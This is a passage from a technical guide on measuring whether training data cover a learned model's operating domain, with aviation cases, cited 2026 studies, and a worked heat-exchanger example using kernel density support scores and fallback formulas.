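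U_op = ∫_(E outside S) q(x)·c(x) dx / ∫_E q(x)·c(x) dx,

where q(x) describes how often the system will meet the input x, and c(x) is the harm that an error there would do. The table applies both measures to the takeoff envelope. Apart from the 8 per cent, the figures are assumptions.

| Part of the envelope | Share of volume | Share of takeoffs | Relative harm of an error | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
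| Supported | 62% | 98.9% | 1 | 94.3% |
| Unsupported, below sea level | 8% | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0% |
| Unsupported, fast takeoffs from high airfields | 30% | 0.1% | 50 | 4.8% |

This envelope is 38 per cent unsupported by volume, but only 5.7 per cent unsupported by weighted operation. The measures differ because volume counts every combination equally, including those that aircraft rarely encounter. The weights also change the priorities. Takeoffs below sea level are ten times as common as fast takeoffs from high airfields, but the high-airfield gap matters about five times as much.

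The weighted measure is the better guide to where to spend money, but it depends on a forecast of operations. An airline based at Amsterdam Schiphol, 11 feet below sea level, would make about half of its takeoffs in a strip that another airline might never use. Engineers should report both measures, because volume can be calculated without a forecast.

The forecast q must not come from the training records, because with a false-exclusion budget of 1 per cent, the unweighted share would then be near 1 per cent for any dataset, however narrow. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, recommend that engineers base each parameter's expected distribution on the first available of these sources: real operational data, representative simulations, a physically reasonable assumption, and expert judgement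 or existing standards. If none is available, engineers should mark the distribution as undefined.

A poor forecast can make data appear to have a gap that isn't there. In one example, Stefani and colleagues assumed a broad normal distribution for the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Most of the simulated data lay within 500 feet, and the KL divergence between the assumed and simulated distributions was 1.04, about twice their limit for a "fail". They attribute the high divergence partly to the assumption, since altitude differences in realistic encounters are mostly small.

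*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures that de Gelder and colleagues introduced for automated vehicles. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded driving scenarios cover, and the second is how much of the driving data fits the catalogue of scenario categories. The second is a useful test of the ODD description, because driving that fits no category may involve a condition that the engineers forgot to list.

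### Counting filled cells

EASA's guidance asks for test data that cover the whole ODD, but gives no method for showing it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose the following procedure:

1. Combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if this hides no difference that matters for safety.
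2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. Divide each parameter into intervals, with narrower ones where safety depends more on the exact value.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one record, and list the empty ones as scenarios to run.

Coverage is sufficient only when no cell is empty. Stefani and colleagues applied the procedure to a vertical collision-avoidance system, using 1.97 million rows of simulated data from earlier work. They had no parameters to combine, and they divided each parameter's range into intervals of equal width.

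| Stage | Cells | Cells with data |
|---|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 | Not reported |
| Without the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical speed | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| Without impossible or non-critical encounters | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The last reduction uses two rules. In these scenarios only one aircraft climbs or descends, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. If a near-collision means a vertical gap of at most 100 feet, then with τ seconds left before the closest approach, the aircraft can come into conflict only if their gap is now at most

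h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

With ten seconds left, for example, the limit is 633 feet. The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The rule on altitude is convincing because it follows from the aircraft's motion. The rule on diverging aircraft is riskier, because a wrong advisory to climb could send a descending aircraft back towards the one above it and make a harmless encounter dangerous. The cells for diverging aircraft need data unless something else stops the system from using the model's output there. The largest reduction came from leaving out two inputs, the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical speed. Stefani and colleagues justify this by saying that the first doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter and the second never changed in their scenarios. But the previous advisory still affects the model's output,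 so a cell with data for one advisory may have none for the other eight.

The 1.97 million rows filled only 6,455 cells, an average of about 305 rows per filled cell. Engineers can still use the list of empty cells to decide what to simulate next. Stefani and colleagues caution that a filled cell shows only that a scenario reached it, not that the model behaved correctly there. One record in a cell may also be too few to pass the support check.

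Counting filled cells becomes unworkable as parameters are added, because each record can fill only one cell. With ten intervals per parameter, 1.97 million records could at best fill every cell for six parameters, 20 per cent of the cells for seven and 2 per cent for eight. For the helicopter's 14 flight parameters, they could fill about two cells in every 100 million. The result also depends on interval width. With eight parameters, halving the width of every interval multiplies the number of cells by 256 without changing the data.

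Checking each parameter separately avoids this problem but misses most gaps. In their study of distributions, Stefani and colleagues also used 1.97 million rows of vertical data and found data in all the time intervals, 90 per cent of the altitude-difference intervals and 64 per cent of the vertical-speed intervals. Joint coverage in the cell count was only about 3 per cent. The cell count used somewhat different ranges and intervals, but these differences are too small to explain the much lower coverage.

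One compromise, which EASA's guidance anticipates, is to check every pair of parameters. With ten intervals per parameter, the helicopter's 91 pairs give 9,100 cells, which is manageable. However, a dataset can contain fast takeoffs from high airfields, fast takeoffs in hot weather, and hot-weather takeoffs from high airfields, but no takeoff that combines all three conditions.

Closing unsupported regions will probably take more than one measure. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), the report of a two-year research project for EASA, evaluated methods for judging whether datasets are complete and representative. It found that all of them gave imprecise information and needed careful expert analysis.

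### Three remedies

Collecting data is the best remedy when the condition is common or an error would do great harm, provided that someone can determine the correct answers. Ordinary operation can take too long to supply the data. If a condition occurs in one takeoff in 10,000 and the model needs 300 examples, engineers would have to record about 3 million takeoffs. They can instead arrange special flights or run simulations, but a simulator may be wrong in the same unusual conditions that lack real data. If simulated data fill the region, the support check confirms only that an input resembles the simulations. Engineers can test the simulator's answers against a few real records from the region that were kept out of training.

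Adding scenarios to fill rare cells also makes the dataset less like ordinary operation. Engineers should use these records for training and separate tests, and keep the calibration set in operational proportions. Stefani and colleagues propose checking each parameter's distribution before checking combinations, because new data would invalidate an earlier check of combinations. This is a smaller problem than the distorted distribution, because under their rule of one record per cell, a filled cell stays filled when records are added.

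Narrowing the envelope is appropriate when nobody needs the condition, or when no fallback works there. It takes little effort, and testers can easily check a fixed limit, but the whole system loses permission to operate in that region. People or software must also be able to enforce the limit. An operator can decide not to use an airfield, but an aircraft restricted to clear weather can still encounter fog on the way.

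Keeping the region and permanently assigning it to the fallback makes sense when the system must operate there but the condition is rare, as with takeoffs below sea level. The system can then switch before it enters the region, without waiting for a score to drop. But someone must maintain and test two functions, and crews may get little practice with the one they seldom use. The concept of operations should describe the arrangement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* says the scenarios in the concept of operations must include operation outside the designed conditions, to make the fallback and the system's limitations clear.

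### Coverage in a stream-finishing surrogate

When simulations supply the missing data, engineers can choose which ones to run. In stream finishing, a machine holds a part still in a rotating container of abrasive grains, which smooth the part's surface. The pattern of wear depends on the part's orientation, and simulating one orientation takes hours. In *Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields*, Kumar, Saikiran and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate model to predict wear on a flat steel block with 696 feasible orientations.

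They summarised each orientation by the mean and standard deviation of 11 geometric features over the block's surface. They measured the distance from each orientation to its nearest neighbour and took the 95th percentile of these distances, 1.21, as the threshold. Starting from a small set, they repeatedly added the orientation farthest from those already chosen until all 696 lay within the threshold of a chosen one, which took 52 simulations.

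By the distance rule, every orientation was now supported. But on 14 orientations kept out of training, the surrogate's average R² (the share of variation in the simulated results that it explained) was only 0.38 and 0.33 for the two components of impact speed and 0.42 for the rate of impacts. The way the threshold was set helps to explain these low scores. About 5 per cent of the orientations, or 35, had no neighbour within the threshold, so each had to be simulated directly, which left about 17 simulations to cover the other 660.

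Kumar and colleagues then used an ensemble of 12 networks to choose more simulations. In each of four rounds, they added the ten orientations where the networks' predictions differed most. With 92 simulations, the R² values rose to 0.86, 0.83 and 0.90. Some of this improvement would probably have come from any 40 extra simulations, and 14 test orientations of one simple block are a small sample. Even so, the results are a clear reason not to treat a distance threshold as evidence of accuracy. Engineers can use distance to place the first simulations, but should use measured errors to decide when to stop.

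### Trust along the planned flight

A design search may not need a model that is reliable throughout the envelope. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for glider wings and the control commands to fly them. Their surrogate model predicts the forces on a wing from its shape, its angle to the airflow and its Reynolds number, which depends on speed and size. It also gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

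For each new wing, the software calculates the best flight path and requires a confidence of at least 0.6 at the conditions on or near that path, so the required region changes with the design. Requiring this confidence everywhere would reject good wings because of conditions they never fly in, and a fixed list could leave out conditions on a new wing's path.

Affinita and colleagues tested the rule on a glider that had to land in a short distance. They compared the surrogate with XFoil, the airflow program that had produced its training data.

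| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted landing cost (lower is better) | 192 | 160 |
| Surrogate's confidence | 0.97 | Almost 0 |
| Median error against XFoil | 3.5% | 13%, where XFoil gave a result |

Without the rule, the search found a wing that looked 17 per cent better, but its upper surface crossed its lower surface. XFoil produced no result at 92 per cent of the conditions near the wing's flight path.

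The same idea can reduce the work before release, because a machine on a fixed route needs support only near the conditions on that route. However, Affinita and colleagues used planned paths in simulation, and a gust could push a real glider far off its planned path. Engineers should account for such disturbances when they set the width of the supported band, and still check each input in flight.

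### Sorting flagged inputs

Once the system is in service, the fallback plan determines the immediate response to a flagged input, and engineers can investigate the cause later. Some flags will be false exclusions with no special cause, so looking for clusters by aircraft, airfield, date or weather is more useful than studying each flag alone. Engineers should first investigate clusters where an error could do serious harm, even if those clusters are small.

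| Cause | Typical signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or unit error | The flags come from one aircraft or begin after maintenance, another sensor disagrees, or values are wrong by a constant factor such as 3.28 (feet and metres) | Repair the sensor or the software, and keep the faulty records out of training |
| Missing parameter | Records with the same listed values have very different outcomes | Add the parameter to the ODD, set its limits, collect its values and retrain |
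| Legitimate but unvisited condition | The sensors agree, the input lies inside the envelope, and the flags begin with a new route or task | Collect data, narrow the envelope or assign the region to the fallback |
| Changed environment | Flags increase across the fleet, or predictions get worse where they used to be good | Find out what changed and which old records still apply, then retrain and recalibrate |

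The search should start with sensor and unit errors, because they can look like the other causes and are usually the easiest to rule out. A missing parameter seldom triggers the support check and is more likely to cause an impossible output or a large error that someone discovers later, so the log should include those cases too.

Old data remains correct when a model meets an unvisited condition, but may not when the environment changes. If an airline starts flying to a high airfield, its records from other airfields are still correct. But if it fits new engines to the whole fleet, the old records may no longer describe how its aircraft perform. In that case, a model trained on old and new records together would learn a mixture of the old and new performance.

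### Why flagged inputs need review before training

Training on flagged inputs can teach the system the conditions it lacked, but these inputs often come without a correct answer, so they can't all be added to the training set automatically. Suppose the helicopter's support check rejects a takeoff, and the system falls back on the conventional weight sum with its pessimistic margin. If a program stored that sum as the true weight, the model would learn to overestimate. A correct label would require someone to weigh the helicopter or verify the load.

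A density estimate needs no labels, so the program could add the takeoff to it without any. The training-supported region would then expand to include a condition the model had learned nothing about.

Adding inputs to the calibration set can also change the threshold. In the earlier example with 999 calibration records, the threshold was the tenth-lowest score. Suppose a program adds 20 flagged inputs, all with scores below that threshold. The set now has 1,019 records, and the formula still selects the tenth-lowest score. Of the 29 scores below the old threshold, only nine are below the new one. The check is now more lenient only because the program counted flagged inputs as normal.

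The opposite can happen with a kernel density estimate, which divides by the number of records. If engineers add 10,000 records from a new region to 10,000 old ones, the estimated density in parts of the old region far from the new one falls by half. If the threshold stays the same, the check may start to reject conditions that the model handles well.

Automatic additions could also hide a hazard. If crews regularly take off in a crosswind that engineers forgot to forbid, the condition would eventually become well supported and the flags would stop, even though the takeoffs would be no safer.

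### Enlarging the supported region

Before engineers enlarge the region, they need to repeat most of the work that justified the original one:

1. Check the new records for faults, duplicates and missing labels, and assign whole flights to training, calibration or testing.
2. Review the hazards of the new condition, and update the envelope and the system's safety assessment.
3. Retrain the model and test it in the old region as well as the new one, because retraining can make earlier predictions worse.
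4. Estimate the density again, and recalibrate the threshold on the updated calibration set.
5. Test prediction errors in the new region on flights that influenced neither the model nor the threshold.
6. Measure both coverage shares again, and test the switch to the fallback at the new boundary.
7. Repeat any proof that depended on the old limits or the old model, such as the helicopter system's check for numerical overflow.

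If engineers keep the model and only lower the threshold, they can skip retraining, but they still need evidence that the model's errors are acceptable in the added region. Whether or not they retrain, they should store the model, density estimate, threshold and envelope under one version number so that an aircraft doesn't receive a new threshold with an old model. Before switching, they can run the new version in the background, without using its output, and compare it with the current one.

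Regulators have so far addressed such changes only in general terms. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA makes configuration control part of AI assurance, and change management part of the evidence for introducing an AI system. It also notes that systems may be sensitive to model updates. The paper gives neither a procedure for enlarging a domain nor the amount of new data that would justify it. Under the draft industry standard, the model also cannot update itself in flight.

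EASA says that the effort should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. Enlarging the region for a model that controls an aircraft should therefore require much more evidence than enlarging it for a design tool whose results engineers always check independently. EASA also encourages early, non-binding technical discussions between authorities and applicants. A developer who expects to enlarge the region several times could use these discussions to settle which changes will need a new approval.

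## A worked example with two inputs

This example uses an invented heat exchanger, with invented records and limits, so that readers can check every step with a calculator. The exchanger heats water with steam at 100 °C. A learned model uses the flow Q, in cubic metres per hour, and the inlet temperature T to predict the outlet water temperature. Operators use the prediction to see what a new flow setting would do before they apply it.

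The engineering envelope allows flows (Q) from 20 to 100 m³/h and inlet temperatures (T) from 10 to 60 °C. Equipment downstream cannot take a high flow of warm water, so a joint rule also requires Q + T ≤ 140, with Q in m³/h and T in °C.

### Scaling and scoring the inputs

The first step is to scale both inputs to the range from 0 to 1:

q = (Q − 20)/80 and t = (T − 10)/50.

*Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) scales the inputs for a refinery unit and a gas turbine the same way, using one fixed set of limits for training, testing and later use. The exchanger has eight training records. Four are from winter, when the flow is high and the water is cold, and four are from summer.

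| Season | Flow Q (m³/h) | Inlet temperature T (°C) | Scaled (q, t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 76 | 20 | (0.70, 0.20) |
| Winter | 80 | 22.5 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Winter | 84 | 20 | (0.80, 0.20) |
| Winter | 80 | 17.5 | (0.75, 0.15) |
| Summer | 36 | 45 | (0.20, 0.70) |
| Summer | 40 | 47.5 | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Summer | 44 | 45 | (0.30, 0.70) |
| Summer | 40 | 42.5 | (0.25, 0.65) |

The support score of an input is the average of one Gaussian kernel per record:

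s = (1/N) Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2h²),

where dᵢ is the scaled distance to record i, N is the number of records, and h = 0.1 is the kernel width, equal to 8 m³/h or 5 °C. This is a kernel density estimate without its constant factor. The factor depends on h, so scores are comparable only if they use the same width. The threshold is 0.10, an assumed value, because eight records are far too few to calibrate one.

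The centre of the winter records is at Q = 80 and T = 20, or (0.75, 0.20). Each winter record is 0.05 away, so its kernel contributes exp(−0.0025/0.02) = 0.882. The summer records are too far away to matter. The score is 4 × 0.882/8 = 0.44, well above the threshold, so the system may use the model.

### The gap between winter and summer

In spring the plant might run at Q = 60 and T = 32.5, exactly halfway between the winter and summer centres. The scaled input is (0.50, 0.45). Four records have a squared distance of 0.1025 from it, and the other four 0.1525. Their kernels contribute 0.00595 and 0.00049 each, so the score is

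(4 × 0.00595 + 4 × 0.00049)/8 = 0.003.

The midpoint is therefore an unsupported input, but simpler checks would accept it. Both values are within the engineering limits and the ranges of the training records, and their sum is 92.5, far below 140. The midpoint is also the average of all eight records, which puts it inside the convex hull and gives it a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

Ansar and colleagues limited the Mahalanobis distance when they searched for good operating points, and they trained a second network to predict the errors of the first. In the refinery case, many points within the distance limit had large predicted errors. A second network is a useful addition where there are data, but at the exchanger's midpoint it would have no more records to learn from than the first.

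Schweidtmann and colleagues showed how wrong a model can be when a convex hull spans two clusters. They trained a network on points from two separate circles and searched for its lowest prediction. When they limited the search to the convex hull, it returned a point where the prediction was −5.1 and the error 3.65. When they instead used a one-class support vector machine as the limit, which excluded that point, the search returned a point with an error of 0.01. On data from two ovals, both limits led to the same point, with an error of 0.13, so a gap in the data does not always lead to a large error.

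### Changing the kernel width

Wide kernels can hide the gap, as with the two speeds of the ship's engine. This table compares the midpoint with the winter centre and with the training records. Each record's score is the average of the other seven records' kernels, and the table gives the highest of the eight scores.

| Kernel width h | Winter centre | Best training record, left out of its own score | Midpoint |
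|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

At a width of 0.2, the midpoint passes the old threshold of 0.10 but would still fail a threshold of 0.30. At a width of 0.3, the midpoint scores higher than every training record, so any threshold that accepts a training record also accepts the midpoint, and the hole disappears.

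If each training record's score included its own kernel, the records would score between 0.51 and 0.53 at a width of 0.3, and a threshold of 0.505 would seem to separate them from the midpoint. But a new input has no kernel of its own, so this threshold would reject ordinary winter conditions a few cubic metres per hour from the centre.

### Choosing a response at the midpoint

The midpoint is a permitted condition and the operators have not yet changed the flow, so nothing is in danger. They need another way to estimate the outlet temperature, and a heat-balance formula can supply it:

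T_out = T + (100 − T) × (1 − exp(−UA/C)).

C is the heat needed to warm the flowing water by one degree, about 1.16 × Q kilowatts per degree. UA is the exchanger's conductance, the heat that passes through it per degree of temperature difference. In this example, the winter records give a UA of 44 kilowatts per degree and the summer records give 36. Conductance should change smoothly with flow and temperature, so the engineers take 40 at the midpoint and allow for a 10 per cent error. With C = 69.6, the formula gives an outlet temperature of 62.0 °C.

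The formula is a form of the effectiveness-NTU method, a standard way to calculate heat transfer. Thermopedia notes that this method makes the same assumptions as the older one based on mean temperature differences, and that exchangers do not fully comply with them. The 10 per cent allowance has to cover this. Measurement errors add to it, and Tatara and Lupia, in *Assessing heat exchanger performance data using temperature measurement uncertainty*, stress that any calculated acceptance criterion must take errors in temperature and flow into account. For the invented exchanger, the errors are:

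| Source | Assumed error | Effect on the outlet temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 10% | 2.2 °C |
| Flow meter | 2% | 0.4 °C |
| Inlet thermometer | 0.5 °C | 0.3 °C |

If all three errors have the same sign, they total about 3 °C. Suppose the learned model is usually within 0.5 °C in winter and summer. The formula is then much less accurate than the model in those seasons, but at the midpoint only the formula's error has a known limit. If the water must stay below 70 °C, an estimate of at most 65 °C is good enough. If the operators needed the temperature to within 1 °C, they would have to change the flow in small steps and measure the result.

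The formula also gives a rough check on the scaling. Near the midpoint, the outlet temperature falls by about 1.8 °C when the flow increases by one kernel width, and rises by about 2.8 °C when the inlet temperature increases by one kernel width. These effects are similar in size, so it is reasonable to use the same width for both scaled inputs.

### Three more cases

| Case | Engineering limits | Support score | Result |
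|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 100, T = 55 | Breaks the joint rule | almost 0 | In neither region |
| Q = 80, T = 20, after the flow limit drops to 78 | Breaks the flow limit | 0.44 | Supported but forbidden |
| Q = 80, T = 20, with a fouled exchanger | Passes | 0.44 | Passes both checks, but the prediction is wrong |

In the first case, both values are within their ranges, but their sum is 155. The operators must not choose this setting, so it doesn't matter whether the heat-balance formula could predict the outcome. At an inlet temperature of 55 °C, the highest permitted flow is 85 m³/h.

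In the second case, the flow limit changes but the records do not. The winter centre keeps its score, and the system must still refuse the setting. The change can also expose a programming error if the software uses the flow limit as a scaling constant. A flow of 76 m³/h then becomes (76 − 20)/58 = 0.97 instead of 0.70, while the stored records keep their old values. An input with this flow and an inlet temperature of 20 °C is still within the limits and matches a training record exactly, but its score falls from 0.40 to 0.06 and the check rejects it. The software should store the scaling constants separately from the limits.

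In the third case, deposits have built up inside the exchanger and reduced its conductance. *Fast Bayesian equipment condition monitoring via simulation based inference* (2026) represents fouling by

UA = UA_clean/(1 + R),

where R is zero for a clean exchanger. With R = 0.25, the conductance at the winter centre falls from 44 to 35.2, and the heat-balance formula gives an outlet temperature of 45.3 °C instead of 50.2 °C. A model trained on the clean exchanger would still predict about 50 °C. Like slush in the takeoff example, fouling is not among the inputs, so neither check can detect it.

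Switching to the heat-balance formula would not help, because it would use the clean conductance and give the same error. Its 3 °C error limit doesn't apply either, because that limit allows for a 10 per cent fall in conductance and the actual fall is 20 per cent. The engineers have to compare predictions with the measured outlet temperature.

In *Data-Driven Fouling Detection in Refinery Preheat Train Heat Exchangers Using Neural Networks*, Ujević Andrijić and Rimac (2025) use this comparison to detect fouling in a real exchanger. They trained two models on records from the period just after cleaning, which typically lasts about 400 hours before the first signs of fouling. The models then predicted the outlet temperatures of a clean exchanger, and a growing difference from the measured temperatures indicated fouling. Both models were more sensitive to fouling than the effectiveness-NTU method,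 although the one based on boosted decision trees had trouble with unfamiliar conditions.

Engineers can also update the model. *Staying Alive* (2025) reports a test in which fouling raised an unchanged network's mean squared error to 0.78, from 0.20 on its validation data. Further training reduced the error to 0.18. For the invented exchanger, an updated model would be accurate only for the current amount of fouling, and engineers would have to update it again after the next cleaning.

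### Adding four records

To close the gap, the engineers run the exchanger at four settings near the midpoint and record the outlet temperature at each. Two settings have an inlet temperature of 32.5 °C, with flows of 56 and 64 m³/h. The other two have a flow of 60 m³/h, with inlet temperatures of 30 and 35 °C. Each setting is 0.05 from the midpoint in scaled units.

The midpoint's score rises to (4 × 0.882 + 0.026)/12 = 0.30, where 0.026 is the total from the eight old records. The winter centre's score falls from 0.44 to 0.30, because the average now covers 12 records instead of eight. This table covers points on the straight line from the winter centre to the midpoint.

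| Flow (m³/h) | Inlet temperature (°C) | Score with 8 records | Score with 12 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 76 | 22.5 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 72 | 25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 68 | 27.5 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 32.5 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

With eight records, the score falls gradually as spring approaches. Christensen and colleagues suggest using such a decline for graded warnings. Here, a warning triggered by scores below 0.20 would appear at 72 m³/h, before the input becomes unsupported. With 12 records, the whole line is above the threshold. The lowest score on the line, 0.15, is at Q = 70 and T = 26.25, about 0.15 in scaled units from the nearest record. The engineers should retrain the model and test it at that point before they rely on it.

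However, the outer edge of the winter region has moved inwards. An input at Q = 94 and T = 20 used to score 0.115 and now scores 0.077, so the check rejects it under the old threshold even though no winter record has changed. The engineers must therefore set a new threshold. Multiplying the old one by 8/12 gives 0.067, which admits this input and restores the winter region almost exactly.

Schultz and colleagues divide by the highest density at any training record, which gives nearly the same correction here because the three groups of records are equally dense. With ten unmerged copies of each new record, however, the highest density would be near the midpoint, and the density at the centre of the winter data would be only 12 per cent of it. The check would reject that centre because the old threshold corresponds to 25 per cent of the highest density.

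Scaling by the standard deviation, as Schultz and colleagues also do, would increase all the scaled distances when the four new records are added, because those records lie in the middle of the data and reduce both standard deviations by 18 per cent. A fixed kernel width would then cover less of the real range of flows and temperatures. With the fixed limits used here, the distances stay the same.

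With enough data, the engineers would recalibrate the threshold on held-out records instead of multiplying it by a ratio. They should also count the false rejections separately for winter, spring and summer, because the budget limits only the overall rate.
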